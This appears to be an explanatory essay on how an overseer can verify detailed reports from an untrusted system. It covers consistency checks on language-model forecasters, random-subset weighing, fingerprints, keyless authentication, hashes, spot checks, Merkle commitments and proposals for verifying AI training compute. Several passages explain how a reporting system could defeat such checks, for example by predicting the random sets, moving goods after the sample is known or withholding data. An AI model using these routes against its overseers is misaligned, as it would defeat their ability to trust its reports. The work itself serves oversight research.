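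*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) helps explain such successes by proving that this kind of self-improvement works when the pretrained model already approximates the process that generated the data well. Consistency can then extend what the model already gets right. The overseer still needs some reason to trust the pretrained model on the questions at hand.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that the original problem persists. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to mathematics problems and randomly marked one solution in each pair as approved by a character. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. On political statements, almost every method followed the speaker's political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even when prompted for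 correctness. The researchers warn that such failures may go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the correct answers to check against.

### Finding contradictions without a trusted answer

An overseer with no trusted answers can still look for contradictions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, the model must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong. The overseer can't tell which from the contradiction alone, but might be able to with a trusted answer to either question.

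The first system tested was Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. It rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the rating. In 400,000 such tests, the rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.05% of cases. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns should not change the rating either, but ratings differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 artificial positions. A search for contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did.

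Letting the program examine eight times as many possibilities reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Later results for another chess program were more encouraging. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that Stockfish became much more consistent with deeper searches, and that for each position the differences disappeared beyond some depth.

Language models did much worse in 2023. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of future events and of their negations. In 10.9% of pairs, the sum differed from 1 by more than 0.2. On a harder check involving conditional probabilities, the model failed 58.8% of the time. Telling GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite reduced the negation failures to 2.9%, but failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Passing one check was therefore weak evidence that the model was consistent in general.

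Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured different kinds of contradiction on one scale by how much a trader could profit from them. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and its negation 60%. Under their trading rule, a trader who moves an outcome's price from q to p earns ln(p/q) dollars if the outcome occurs and ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it doesn't. A trader who moves the two prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 earns about one cent whether or not the event happens. They counted any guaranteed profit of at least one cent as a failure.

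They also checked whether more consistent forecasters were more accurate. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A positive correlation in the table means that forecasters with smaller contradictions also tended to have smaller errors. The failure rates are for OpenAI's o1-mini on questions from forecasting websites.

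| Check | Requirement | o1-mini failures | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same probability when reworded | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Scores on the conditional check correlated well with accuracy, but scores on the negation check correlated with it in opposite directions on the two sets of questions. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the correlation to better models being both more consistent and more accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks, but its forecasts are useless. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy a particular check, the forecasts became more consistent on that check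 but not reliably more accurate.

Training later made forecasters somewhat more consistent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), reinforcement learning reduced violations on the same benchmark by 15% overall, though consistency on negation got worse. Most models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on two simpler checks, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for outcomes that imply others. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes penalising inconsistency directly during training, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

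In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on next-day stock returns. They asked for the probabilities of 14 overlapping ranges, each in a separate session, and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. One model gave two adjacent ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the combined range 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. Splitting a dollar equally among three bets guaranteed a profit of about 1.1 cents.

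The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More consistent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But Andrews and Sarkar stress that consistency is not the same as accuracy, since a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% never contradicts itself.

Their measure of inconsistency can't fall as they add questions to a fixed set of answers, which supports demanding more detail. But when they asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 ranges in one session, its inconsistency fell almost to zero. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) likewise treats consistency within one chat as a weaker test than consistency across separate chats. An overseer is therefore more likely to find contradictions by asking related questions in separate sessions, although this won't expose a model that answers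 every question from the same false picture.

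## How a few random bits can tie down a report of any length

A consistent false report can pass because the system can predict which reading it has to match. The owner can remove that advantage by waiting until the system has filed its list and then choosing at random what to weigh.

Suppose the sealed scale has a sensor under every crate and can show the total weight of any set of crates the owner names. Weighing the whole warehouse twenty times is no better than weighing it once, because an exact scale shows the same total every time. A list that overstates one crate by 50 kilograms and understates another by the same amount passes all twenty weighings.

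Suppose instead that the owner waits for the list and then tosses a coin for each crate. The owner weighs together all the crates whose coins came up heads, and compares the reading with the sum of their listed weights. If the owner does this twenty times with fresh tosses, a false list passes every check with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, or about 1 in a million.

### Why random halves work

Suppose a list is false, with at least one crate's weight wrong by d kilograms. All possible sets of crates can be sorted into pairs that differ only in whether they include that crate. The list's errors on the two sets in a pair differ by d. Since d is not zero, the list can match the scale on at most one of them, so it fails on at least half of all sets. Coin tosses make every set equally likely, so the list passes one weighing with probability at most 1/2, and twenty independent weighings with probability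 at most (1/2)²⁰.

The argument holds whatever the other entries are, so the system can't protect a false entry by adding more. A list with one false entry passes a weighing only when the coin leaves that crate out, which happens half the time. A list that moves 50 kilograms between two crates passes when the set includes both or neither, which is also half the time. A list with four false entries, two raised by 50 kilograms and two lowered by 50, can pass a check of 2,047 fixed sums over the aisles and positions, but it passes a random weighing only when the set holds equally many raised and lowered crates, which is true in 6 cases out of 16. Its chance of passing twenty random weighings is about 1 in 330 million.

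Each reading fits in 28 bits, so a trusted signal of twenty readings takes 560 bits. The owner needs only the last eight binary digits of each reading, because no entry can be wrong by a multiple of 256 kilograms, which cuts the signal to 160 bits. If the state is a digital record, one bit per test is enough. The owner picks a random set of the record's bits and asks whether it contains an odd or even number of ones. By the same pairing, a false record fails exactly half of all such tests, so k trusted bits give a soundness error of 2⁻ᵏ for a record of any length. No test that always accepts true records can do noticeably better when there are vastly more possible records than k-bit values, because any rule for computing the value then gives the same result for at least about one pair of records in 2ᵏ.

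Bellare, Garay and Rabin (1998), in *Fast Batch Verification for Modular Exponentiation and Digital Signatures*, applied the idea to a common task in cryptography, checking that gˣ = y for many pairs of x and y. If every pair is correct, raising g to the sum of the x values gives the product of the y values. But this check misses errors that cancel, as a single weighing of the whole warehouse does. Repeating it on l random subsets reduces the chance of missing an error to 2⁻ˡ, and Bellare and colleagues suggest an l of about 60. A faster version gives each pair a random weight instead of including it or leaving it out, and needs one full-length exponentiation instead of l.

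A failed weighing shows that the list is false but not where. The owner can find a false entry by splitting the failed set in two and weighing one part. If that part agrees with the list, the error is in the other. By halving the set each time, the owner can find a single misreported crate within twenty further weighings.

### Testing a message and conveying it

Twenty random weighings stay within the limit of 2ᵏ cells. For any one draw of twenty sets, the 560 bits of readings leave an average cell of at least 2^8,388,048 lists, and every list in the true cell would pass. The weighings are still very likely to catch a false list because the system has to file before the draw, and a false list that falls in the true cell for one draw falls outside it for nearly all the others.

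The owner could learn almost nothing about any particular crate from the readings alone. All the detail comes from the list, and the readings only help the owner decide whether to accept it.

Information theorists have measured how much easier it is to test a message than to convey it. *Identification via channels* (Ahlswede and Dueck, 1989) studies a receiver who only wants to know whether the sender sent one particular message. In Shannon's problem, where the receiver must work out which message was sent, n uses of a noisy channel can convey one of about 2ⁿᶜ possible messages, where C is the channel's capacity in bits per use. For the yes-or-no question, the number of possible messages rises to about 2 to the power 2ⁿᶜ.

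Brüche, Mross and colleagues (2024), in *Converse Techniques for Identification via Channels*, trace the difference to how the receiver interprets the channel's output. To recover a message, the receiver must assign each possible message a separate set of outputs, with no overlap between sets. To test for a message, the receiver needs only a set of outputs that count as "yes" for it. The "yes" sets of different messages can overlap, as long as each message rarely produces an output in another's set.

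A noiseless 3-bit signal, for example, has 8 possible outputs, so the receiver can tell at most 8 messages apart. But there are 256 sets of outputs that could count as "yes" when the receiver tests for a particular message. In general, k bits allow 2 to the power 2ᵏ such sets. The receiver can't distinguish two messages with the same "yes" set, so it can test for at most that many messages. A low error rate requires using far fewer sets, since most pairs overlap too much, but Ahlswede and Dueck proved that the number still grows doubly exponentially. The crate list is 2²³ bits long, so by this limit a one-way signal that carries its own random choice needs at least 23 bits.

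*Performance Analysis of Identification Codes* (Derebeyoğlu, Deppe and Ferrara, 2020) describes a practical construction. The sender encodes the message as a long string of symbols, called a codeword, picks a random position in it, and sends the position and the symbol there. The receiver encodes the message it is checking for and looks at the same position. If the symbols match, it answers "yes". When any two codewords of length n differ in at least d positions, a wrong message passes with probability at most 1 − d/n. Most of the transmitted bits can describe the position, since the symbol may be very short.

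Without the sender's random choice, each message would always produce the same k-bit signal, and on a noiseless channel the receiver could test for at most 2ᵏ messages. The definition has to limit the highest error over all pairs of messages. Derebeyoğlu and colleagues note that limiting only the average error would admit bad codes with an infinite rate.

When an overseer checks a report this way, the message in mind is the report and the sender is the trusted source.

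### Fingerprints from polynomials

Choosing twenty random sets of crates requires 20,971,520 coin tosses. If the owner has to send the results to the scale, the instructions are two and a half times as long as the list. A polynomial fingerprint replaces all the tosses with one random number.

Split the record into m blocks and treat each block as a number, a₁ to aₘ. Choose a random number r and compute

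F(r) = a₁ + a₂r + a₃r² + … + aₘrᵐ⁻¹

The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which we can add, subtract, multiply and divide, such as the remainders after division by a prime. If two records differ, subtracting one fingerprint from the other gives a polynomial that is not zero everywhere and has degree at most m − 1. It therefore equals zero for at most m − 1 values of r. In a field of q numbers, two different records share a fingerprint with probability at most (m − 1)/q.

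For example, four crates weigh 100, 60, 40 and 90 kilograms, and a false list gives their weights as 50, 60, 90 and 90, which have the same total. The two fingerprints, calculated using remainders after division by 257, compare as follows.

| Random number r | Fingerprint of the true list | Fingerprint of the false list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 72 | 222 |

The difference between the two fingerprints is 50 − 50r², which is zero only when r is 1 or 256, so the false list passes for 2 of the 257 possible values of r. It passes when r is 1 because the fingerprint is then the total weight, which the false list was built to match.

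The same calculation works for very large files. A one-gigabyte file has 2³³ bits, or 2²⁷ blocks of 64 bits. In a field of 2⁶⁴ numbers, the soundness error is at most (2²⁷ − 1)/2⁶⁴, which is below 2⁻³⁷, or 1 in 137 billion. The fingerprint takes 64 bits and the random number another 64. Such short fingerprints are enough for such long files because doubling the length of the file only doubles the error bound, while each extra bit in the block size more than halves it.

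If the reporter knows r before filing the report, the fingerprint is just another fixed sum. The reporter can change one block however it likes, then adjust a second block to restore the fingerprint's true value.

### A wide insecure channel beside a narrow trusted one

So far, the owner has received the list before making the random choice, and the system couldn't interfere with it. Suppose instead that a sealed recorder in the warehouse holds the true list, but its only data link to the owner runs through the system. The system can read, delay or replace anything on the link, in either direction. The owner can also read a short number from the recorder's display. The system can see the display and temporarily block the owner's view of it, but can't change what it shows.

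People face this problem when they pair wireless devices. Naor, Segev and Smith (2006), in *Tight Bounds for Unconditional Authentication Protocols*, give the example of someone who, when connecting a DVD player to a home network, reads a short message from the player and types it into a computer. They consider it reasonable to ask a person to copy 20 or 40 bits this way, but not 160.

If the owner never sends anything back, a short display gives no protection against a system with unlimited computing power. Wang and Safavi-Naini proved this first, and *Practical Unconditionally Secure Two-channel Message Authentication* (Mashatan and Stinson, 2009) gives a short proof by counting. Call each possible display value a tag. Some tags may be acceptable for only one list, but if there are more lists than tags, at least one list has no such tag. When the recorder holds that list, any tag it shows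 is also acceptable for some other list. The system can then succeed every time by holding back the true list until the tag appears, finding a false list that fits the tag, and sending that to the owner.

If the recorder's list is random, the attack fails with probability at most the number of possible tags divided by the number of possible lists. With a 40-bit display and the 8,388,608-bit crate list, that is at most 1 in 2^8,388,568. Choosing the fingerprint at random doesn't prevent the attack, because the system sees the random number on the display before it has to deliver a list. The proof assumes that the recorder and owner share no secret key and that the system can delay the owner's reading of the display.

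Letting the owner reply changes the result completely. The simplest protocol in Mashatan and Stinson's paper has three steps:

1. The recorder sends its list and a random number c over the link.
2. The owner receives a list and a number, which the system may have altered, then picks a random number r and sends it back.
3. The recorder receives a value for r, which the system may also have altered. It computes the list's fingerprint at that value, adds c, and displays both the value and the result.

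The owner accepts if the display shows the correct r and a result that fits the list and number received in the first step. The fingerprint here is a₁r + a₂r² + …, with no constant term. If a₁ were a constant term, the system could raise it and lower c by the same amount without changing the result.

The system exchanges messages separately with the recorder and the owner, and Mashatan and Stinson show that only three ways of ordering these exchanges matter. In one, the system gives the owner a false list and then passes the owner's r to the recorder. Since r comes after both lists, the results agree with probability at most m/q.

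Alternatively, it can finish with the recorder first by sending an invented r, then build a false list to fit the display. The owner will accept the list only if the owner picks the same r, which has probability 1/q.

The system can also obtain r from the owner before the recorder makes its list. This is useful if it can affect what the recorder sees, for example by moving goods between crates to try to make the true list's fingerprint match the false one's. But the recorder picks c afterwards, so the results again match with probability only 1/q.

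Blocks of 38 bits are long enough to keep the soundness error for the crate list below 2⁻²⁰. They divide the list into 220,753 blocks, which gives an error of 220,753/2³⁸, or about 1 in 1.2 million. The display shows two 38-bit numbers, so the trusted signal is 76 bits, or 23 decimal digits.

The random number and result are themselves a short message, so the recorder can shorten the display further by showing a fingerprint of that message instead. With 46-bit blocks, the first fingerprint and its random number take 92 bits. The recorder splits these into four 23-bit blocks and fingerprints them again. This time the recorder picks the random number at which to compute the fingerprint, and the owner supplies the random number to add. The display now needs only 46 bits, or 14 digits, and the soundness error is about 2⁻²¹. The two stages still fit into three steps because the owner can send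 both random numbers together.

Naor and colleagues developed this repeated fingerprinting by improving an earlier technique of Gemmell and Naor, and Mashatan and Stinson then chose the block sizes more economically. With Naor and colleagues' block sizes, the same case takes 56 bits. Each further stage reduces the message to roughly the logarithm of its previous length, so a few more exchanges remove nearly all dependence on the length of the report. In the full protocol, the display needs

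2 log₂(1/ε) + a constant

bits for a soundness error of ε and a report of any length. The number of exchanges grows with the number of times one must take the logarithm of the length to bring it below 2. That number is four for the crate list, and it is at most four for any report shorter than 2^65,536 bits.

Naor and colleagues also proved that the display needs more than 2 log₂(1/ε) − 6 bits if the report is at least slightly longer than the display. For ε = 2⁻²⁰, that means at least 35 bits. The factor of 2 arises because the system can finish with either party first. If it finishes with the owner first, the display the owner expects is already fixed, and the system has to get the recorder to produce it. Only unpredictable bits from the recorder can prevent this, and about log₂(1/ε) of them are needed. If the system finishes with the recorder first, the display is already fixed, and the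 system has to get the owner to accept it with a false list, so the owner must contribute about as many unpredictable bits again. With random weighings, the owner picks the sets after receiving the list and sends them to the scale without interference, so log₂(1/ε) bits are enough.

The extra exchanges are also largely unavoidable. Jiang (2014), in *On the Optimality of Keyless Authentication in a Noisy Model*, studied a variant in which the trusted channel is noisy but the attacker cannot alter its messages. He found a protocol whose trusted message doesn't grow with the report, and proved that no other secure protocol of this kind can save more than about nine rounds compared with his.

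### Hashes and commitments

These limits apply when the system may have unlimited computing power. Cryptography can do better by assuming that some calculations are too long for anyone to carry out.

A *cryptographic hash function* is a fixed public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short value. SHA-256, for example, produces 256 bits. Many files must share the same value, because there are far more possible files than values, but the function is designed to make it infeasible to find two that do. By trial and error, it would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts to find any two files with the same SHA-256 value, and about 2²⁵⁶ to find a second file that matches a given one.

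The recorder can therefore display the hash of its list once, without exchanging anything with the owner or making a random choice. The system gains nothing by seeing the hash early. This guarantee depends on the assumption that finding two different lists with the same hash is infeasible. Researchers found two different files with the same MD5 hash in 2004, and two with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017, though both functions had been widely used.

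Shortening the hash to 20 bits would not work, because the system could try slightly different false lists until one matched. Hoepman (2004), in *The Ephemeral Pairing Problem*, estimates that an attacker needs about 2^(η − 1) attempts to match a check value of η bits. For 20 bits that is about half a million, which is little work for a computer.

A *commitment*, which fixes a value without revealing it, prevents this search. A common method is to publish the hash of the value together with some random padding. In Hoepman's protocol, two devices first exchange commitments to their public keys over the insecure channel. They then exchange short check values over the trusted one, and only afterwards reveal the keys. An attacker must commit to a key before seeing the check value it has to match, and the devices accept only that key, so with 20 bits the attacker has about one chance in a million.

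Vaudenay used commitments to shorten the trusted signal to log₂(1/ε) bits, or 20 bits in the example. According to Naor and colleagues, a signal much shorter than 2 log₂(1/ε) bits is possible only if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they exist, log₂(1/ε) bits are enough. But the protocols that assumed only this were too slow for practical use, and the efficient ones needed stronger assumptions or a trusted source of shared random data.

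The table gives the trusted signal each method needs to protect the crate list with a soundness error of about 2⁻²⁰ or lower.

| Method | Exchange needed? | Limit on the system's computing power? | Trusted bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the whole list | No | No | 8,388,608 |
| SHA-256 hash | No | Yes | 256 |
| One fingerprint | Yes | No | 76 |
| Two fingerprints, Naor and colleagues | Yes | No | 56 |
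| Two fingerprints, Mashatan and Stinson | Yes | No | 46 |
| Lower bound for any protocol | Yes | No | 35 |
| Commitments, Vaudenay | Yes | Yes | 20 |

### Conditions for the guarantee

A soundness error of 2⁻²⁰ means that a false list has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of being accepted. The chance that an accepted list is false also depends on how often the system files false lists. If only one list in a million is true, nearly half of the accepted lists could be false. If the system may file a new false list after each rejection, it has about a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted in 1,048,576 attempts.

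Random weighings tolerate some measurement error, but fingerprints and hashes don't. If each reading can be off by up to 10 kilograms and the owner allows for that, the pairing argument covers only lists with at least one entry wrong by more than 40 kilograms. A fingerprint shows only whether two records are identical, so if the recorder and an honest system round a single weight differently, the owner will almost certainly reject the honest list.

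The trusted source also has to cover everything the report describes. If the scale can't weigh the crates in one aisle, a list that is false only in that aisle always passes, however many sets the owner draws. Each random set contains about half the crates, so on average only one crate in the warehouse is in none of the twenty sets. An owner who had to carry crates to an ordinary scale would move about ten million loads, ten times as many as weighing every crate separately would take. Random sets and fingerprints reduce the number of trusted bits the owner has to receive, but something trustworthy still has to measure or read everything. An overseer who can't arrange that may have to check only a few entries, which gives a weaker guarantee.

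Finally, the owner must draw the random sets after the report is fixed, and the system must be unable to predict them. Suppose the system learns all twenty sets before it files its list. Each crate has a pattern of twenty heads or tails, and there are only 1,048,576 possible patterns for 1,048,576 crates, so about half a million pairs of crates will have the same pattern by chance. On its list, the system can shift weight from one crate to the other in any of these pairs and still pass all twenty weighings. It can do the same if the owner reuses the sets for next month's list after the system has seen them, or draws them with a random-number generator whose output the system can predict. The crates must also stay as they are until the weighing is over. If the system can move goods after it learns which crates the owner will weigh, it can make the warehouse match the list.

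## Spot checks on a committed record

Suppose the warehouse has no scale beneath it, and the owner has only a scale that weighs one crate at a time. The owner waits for the system to file its list, then makes *spot checks* by choosing some crates at random, weighing them, and comparing their weights with the list.

### What a sample can rule out

If a share ε of the entries is false, a crate drawn at random has a true entry with probability 1 − ε. The list therefore passes m independent checks with probability

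(1 − ε)ᵐ

When 1% of the entries are false, 300 checks miss them all with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the owner finds at least one false entry about 95% of the time. When only one entry is false, a draw of 300 different crates includes it with probability 300/1,048,576, or about 0.03%.

| Crates weighed | Chance of catching 1% false | Chance of catching 0.1% false | Chance of catching one false crate |
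|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% | 1% |

The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the warehouse, so catching a list that is 1% false takes as many checks among a billion crates as among a million. The owner needs about 3/ε checks for a 95% chance of catching a false list, because (1 − ε) to the power 3/ε is close to e⁻³, or 5%. Reducing the soundness error to 2⁻²⁰ for lists that are at least 1% false takes 1,380 checks.

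Twenty random sets are enough to reach that error, even if only one entry in the list is false. With spot checks, the owner would have to weigh 95% of the warehouse to have a 95% chance of finding that entry.

Spot checks thus limit the share of entries that are false, but not the harm that one false entry can do. Even 300 successful checks give almost no protection to a forklift driver who relies on the list for one particular crate. Small errors can also add up. If just under 1% of the entries are each wrong by 255 kilograms in the same direction, the total is off by about 2.7 million kilograms, or 2% of a typical total. A sealed scale would rule out that error, so an owner who has one gains from using it alongside spot checks.

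Spot checks work better when the checker knows where false entries are likely to be. If the system invents every entry for one aisle, a random sample of 300 crates has only about a 25% chance of including any from that aisle. Drawing one crate from each of the 1,024 aisles takes about three times as much work but is certain to include one with an invented entry.

### Defining "nearly correct"

*Spot-Checkers* (Ergün, Kannan and colleagues, 1999) gives a general definition of this kind of guarantee. A program P is supposed to compute a function f, such as sorting a list. The checker must take much less time than reading the whole input and output would, so on large problems it can't redo the work.

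The definition needs a *distance*, a rule for measuring how far the program's input and output are from a correct pair. Given an input x and a tolerance ε, a spot-checker must do the following with probability at least 3/4:

- accept if P(x) is exactly correct
- reject if the pair x and P(x) is more than ε away from every correct pair y and f(y).

The definition lets the checker pass or fail an output that is wrong but within the tolerance. Ergün and colleagues rejected a looser definition that would only require the checker to catch each wrong output with some probability. A checker could then pass a wildly wrong output most of the time.

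For the crate list, a natural distance is the share of false entries. Sorting needs a different distance, because the list 2, 3, …, n, 1 has the wrong number in every position but can be sorted by moving the 1 to the front. Ergün and colleagues therefore count the insertions and deletions needed to turn the output into the correct list (two in this case) and divide by the list's length. They set the distance to infinity if the two inputs differ or the output has the wrong length.

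A poorly chosen distance can make a check worthless. Suppose a program reports whether a network is *bipartite*, meaning its points fall into two groups with links only between the groups. Adding a triangle to any network makes it non-bipartite. If a slightly altered network counts as close to the original, the answer "not bipartite" is always nearly correct, so the checker never has to reject it. Making the distance infinite whenever the inputs differ, as in the sorting case, avoids this.

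### Testing whether a list is in order

Suppose the system files the crates' serial numbers, all different, and states that they are in ascending order. An obvious test is to pick random neighbours in the list and check that the second number is larger. It fails badly on the list

n/2 + 1, …, n, 1, …, n/2

Each half is in order, and the only neighbours out of order are n and 1, where the halves meet. With 1,048,576 entries, comparing a random pair of neighbours finds that pair with probability 1 in 1,048,575. Yet half the entries would have to move to put the list in order. Raskhodnikova (2025), in *Sublinear Algorithms*, makes the same point with the list 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0.

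Comparing two random entries from anywhere in the list catches this example about half the time. But it rarely catches a long list that runs 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on, where only neighbours are out of order. Half the entries would again have to move, and the chance that a comparison finds an out-of-order pair is again only 1/(n − 1).

Ergün and colleagues' test uses *binary search*, the method people use to find a word in a dictionary. To look for a number, the checker reads the middle entry, decides which half the number should be in, reads the middle of that half, and continues until it finds the number or runs out of entries. The test is then:

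1. Pick a random entry of the list.
2. Search for its number by binary search, as if its position were unknown.
3. Reject the list if the search does not find it.
4. Repeat a number of times proportional to 1/ε.

A binary search of the list 5, 6, 7, 8, 1, 2, 3, 4 that starts at the fourth entry, 8, fails to find 1, 2, 3 or 4. Each is smaller than 8, so the search goes left, but all four are in the right half. Searches for the other four numbers succeed. Searching for a randomly chosen entry therefore exposes the list as unsorted with probability 1/2, and the same is true of the version with a million entries.

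The test works on every list because the good entries, meaning those for which the search succeeds, are always in ascending order. The searches for any two good entries start at the same middle entry and separate at some point. The entry where they separate is at least as large as the good entry that comes earlier in the list and no larger than the one that comes later. It can equal only one of them, so the earlier one is smaller.

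If more than a share ε of the entries must be removed to leave the list in order, then more than a share ε are not good. Each search therefore exposes the list with probability greater than ε, and the sampling formula gives the chance that repeated searches will expose it. For ε = 1%, 300 searches expose such a list about 95% of the time. Each search reads at most 21 of the 1,048,576 entries, so the whole test reads at most 6,300, or 0.6% of the list.

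The running time is proportional to (log n)/ε. Raskhodnikova gives the best possible running time as log(εn)/ε, up to a constant factor, so little improvement is possible. By comparison, deciding whether a list is perfectly sorted requires reading all of it.

A sorted list can still contain invented numbers, so Ergün and colleagues add a second test that picks random numbers from the original unsorted input and searches for them in the output. In the warehouse, the owner would read the serial numbers off a few random crates and look them up in the report. Without this step, the owner would only be checking that the report is internally consistent, without comparing it to the state.

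### Committing to a record too large to hand over

So far, the owner has held a complete copy of the list, but some records are too large to hand over and some contain secrets. If the owner instead asks for entries one at a time, the system doesn't need a fixed list and can make up each answer to fit the questions it has been asked.

A hash of the whole list would fix its contents in advance, but the owner would need the whole list to check any entry against the hash. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by hashing the list in stages.

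For the four crates that weigh 100, 60, 40 and 90 kilograms, the system hashes each entry separately to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It then hashes h₁ and h₂ together to get h₁₂, and h₃ and h₄ together to get h₃₄. Finally, it hashes h₁₂ and h₃₄ together to get the *root*, the only value it has to send before the owner draws the sample.

Suppose the owner draws the third crate. The system *opens* that entry by sending the weight, 40, and the hashes h₄ and h₁₂. The owner hashes the weight to get h₃, combines h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₁₂ with h₃₄, and compares the result with the root. To pass off 50 kilograms as the committed entry, the system would have to find two different inputs with the same hash, which a good hash function makes infeasible. The order in which the owner combines the hashes also fixes the entry's position, so the system can't present another crate's entry as the third.

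For 1,048,576 crates, the tree has 20 levels above the entries. With SHA-256, the root takes 256 bits and each opening includes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to each opening, so an opening from a record with a trillion entries includes 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes. A weight has only 256 possible values, so anyone could find it from its hash by trying them all. A system can keep the unopened entries private by adding random padding to each entry before hashing.

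The root fixes what the system reported, whether or not it is true. The owner still has to weigh the third crate, and has to treat a refusal to open an entry as a failed check. Otherwise the system could refuse whenever a false entry was drawn.

### Shavit's proposal for AI training

Researchers have worked out in some detail how to apply commitments and spot checks to AI computing. A government, or a rival country under a treaty, may want to know whether a company has trained a model that breaks agreed rules. The state is everything the company's chips have computed, and the report is the company's account of it. Permitted and forbidden training runs use the same hardware, so looking at the building doesn't show which kind took place.

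*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a three-part system that relies on how large models are trained. Training adjusts a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over a huge number of small steps. Developers spread a large model's weights over many chips, so each chip always holds an up-to-date piece of the model.

Software built into the chip occasionally copies the weights in memory and records a hash of the copy. It does this at random moments so that the owner cannot prepare. Each hash provides a few hundred bits of information about a computation that may last for months.

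At the data centre, the developer keeps a training record containing the data in the order used, the settings, and full copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. Inspectors who find a hash on a chip ask for the record that explains it. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so they pick some intervals, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, and compare the results. They allow some tolerance because hardware noise makes repeated runs diverge. The retraining runs on a cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the inspectors never see the developer's data.

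The third part is a directory of who owns each specialised AI chip, which inspectors need to draw a fair sample. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips of the necessary quality, so Shavit considered it feasible to count chips as they left the factory and track each one to its owner.

Inspectors then visit a random sample of chips, read their hashes and look for signs of tampering. Suppose a forbidden run requires H operations, each chip performs a operations a day, the run lasts T days, and the owner has C chips. The run occupies at least H/(aT) chips. If each chip records f copies a day on average, and inspectors examine the last D days of its log, a random inspection finds evidence of the run with probability

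q = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−fD))

The first factor is the share of chips involved, and the second is the chance that an involved chip recorded anything in those D days. The inspections miss the run with probability (1 − q)ᵐ, which is the crate formula with q in place of ε.

Shavit's table of examples includes a projected model with 280 billion parameters that takes 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, enough to keep 314 Nvidia H100 chips busy for a year. If the owner has 100,000 chips, the run occupies about 0.3% of them. With one copy every ten days on average and a 30-day log, the second factor is 95%. A 90% chance of catching the run then requires 771 inspections over the year.

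An owner with 10 million chips would need 77,200 inspections a year. The number of inspections grows with the stockpile here because the forbidden run has a fixed size, so it takes up a smaller share of a larger stockpile. For a worldwide stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast, Shavit estimated 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

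The calculation leaves out copies recorded before the run has used H operations, since the owner could have stopped there legally. Its guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least twice the permitted size. It also assumes that one hash is enough to prove a violation, which depends on the training records being hard to fake. Shavit left that as an open problem, because the existing methods for checking such records were rules of thumb without proofs.

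As a partial answer, the chip could log a hash of the planned data and settings at the start of training, which commits the developer to that plan. The developer doesn't yet know what the weights will be at a later snapshot, so they can't choose a false plan to match them. This is harder for reinforcement learning, where much of the data comes from the model's own behaviour during training.

### Recording the traffic instead

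Shavit's design needs chips with trustworthy logging built in. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a system that inspectors could add to existing data centres. The system assumes two hostile governments, neither of which trusts any chip the other has made.

The system records what enters and leaves a group of AI servers. Passive splitters made of fused glass fibre copy the light in the cables to devices called *network taps*. The taps hash the traffic in fixed slices and send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the traffic and receives a copy of everything the taps send out, to confirm that they reveal nothing else. The operator also writes a *manifest* of what each run of hashes represents, such as a model's reply to a particular request. The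 manifest is the detailed, untrusted report, and the hashes commit the operator to the data behind it.

Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to an isolated facility inside the data centre. Computers belonging to the operator, the verifier and a third party each check the data against the hashes, repeat the declared computation, and check whether the rules allow it. They release a verdict only if they agree. If the data is missing or does not match its hash, the operator fails outright. If repeating the computation gives a different result, the operator and the verifier investigate, because a technical fault could be the cause.

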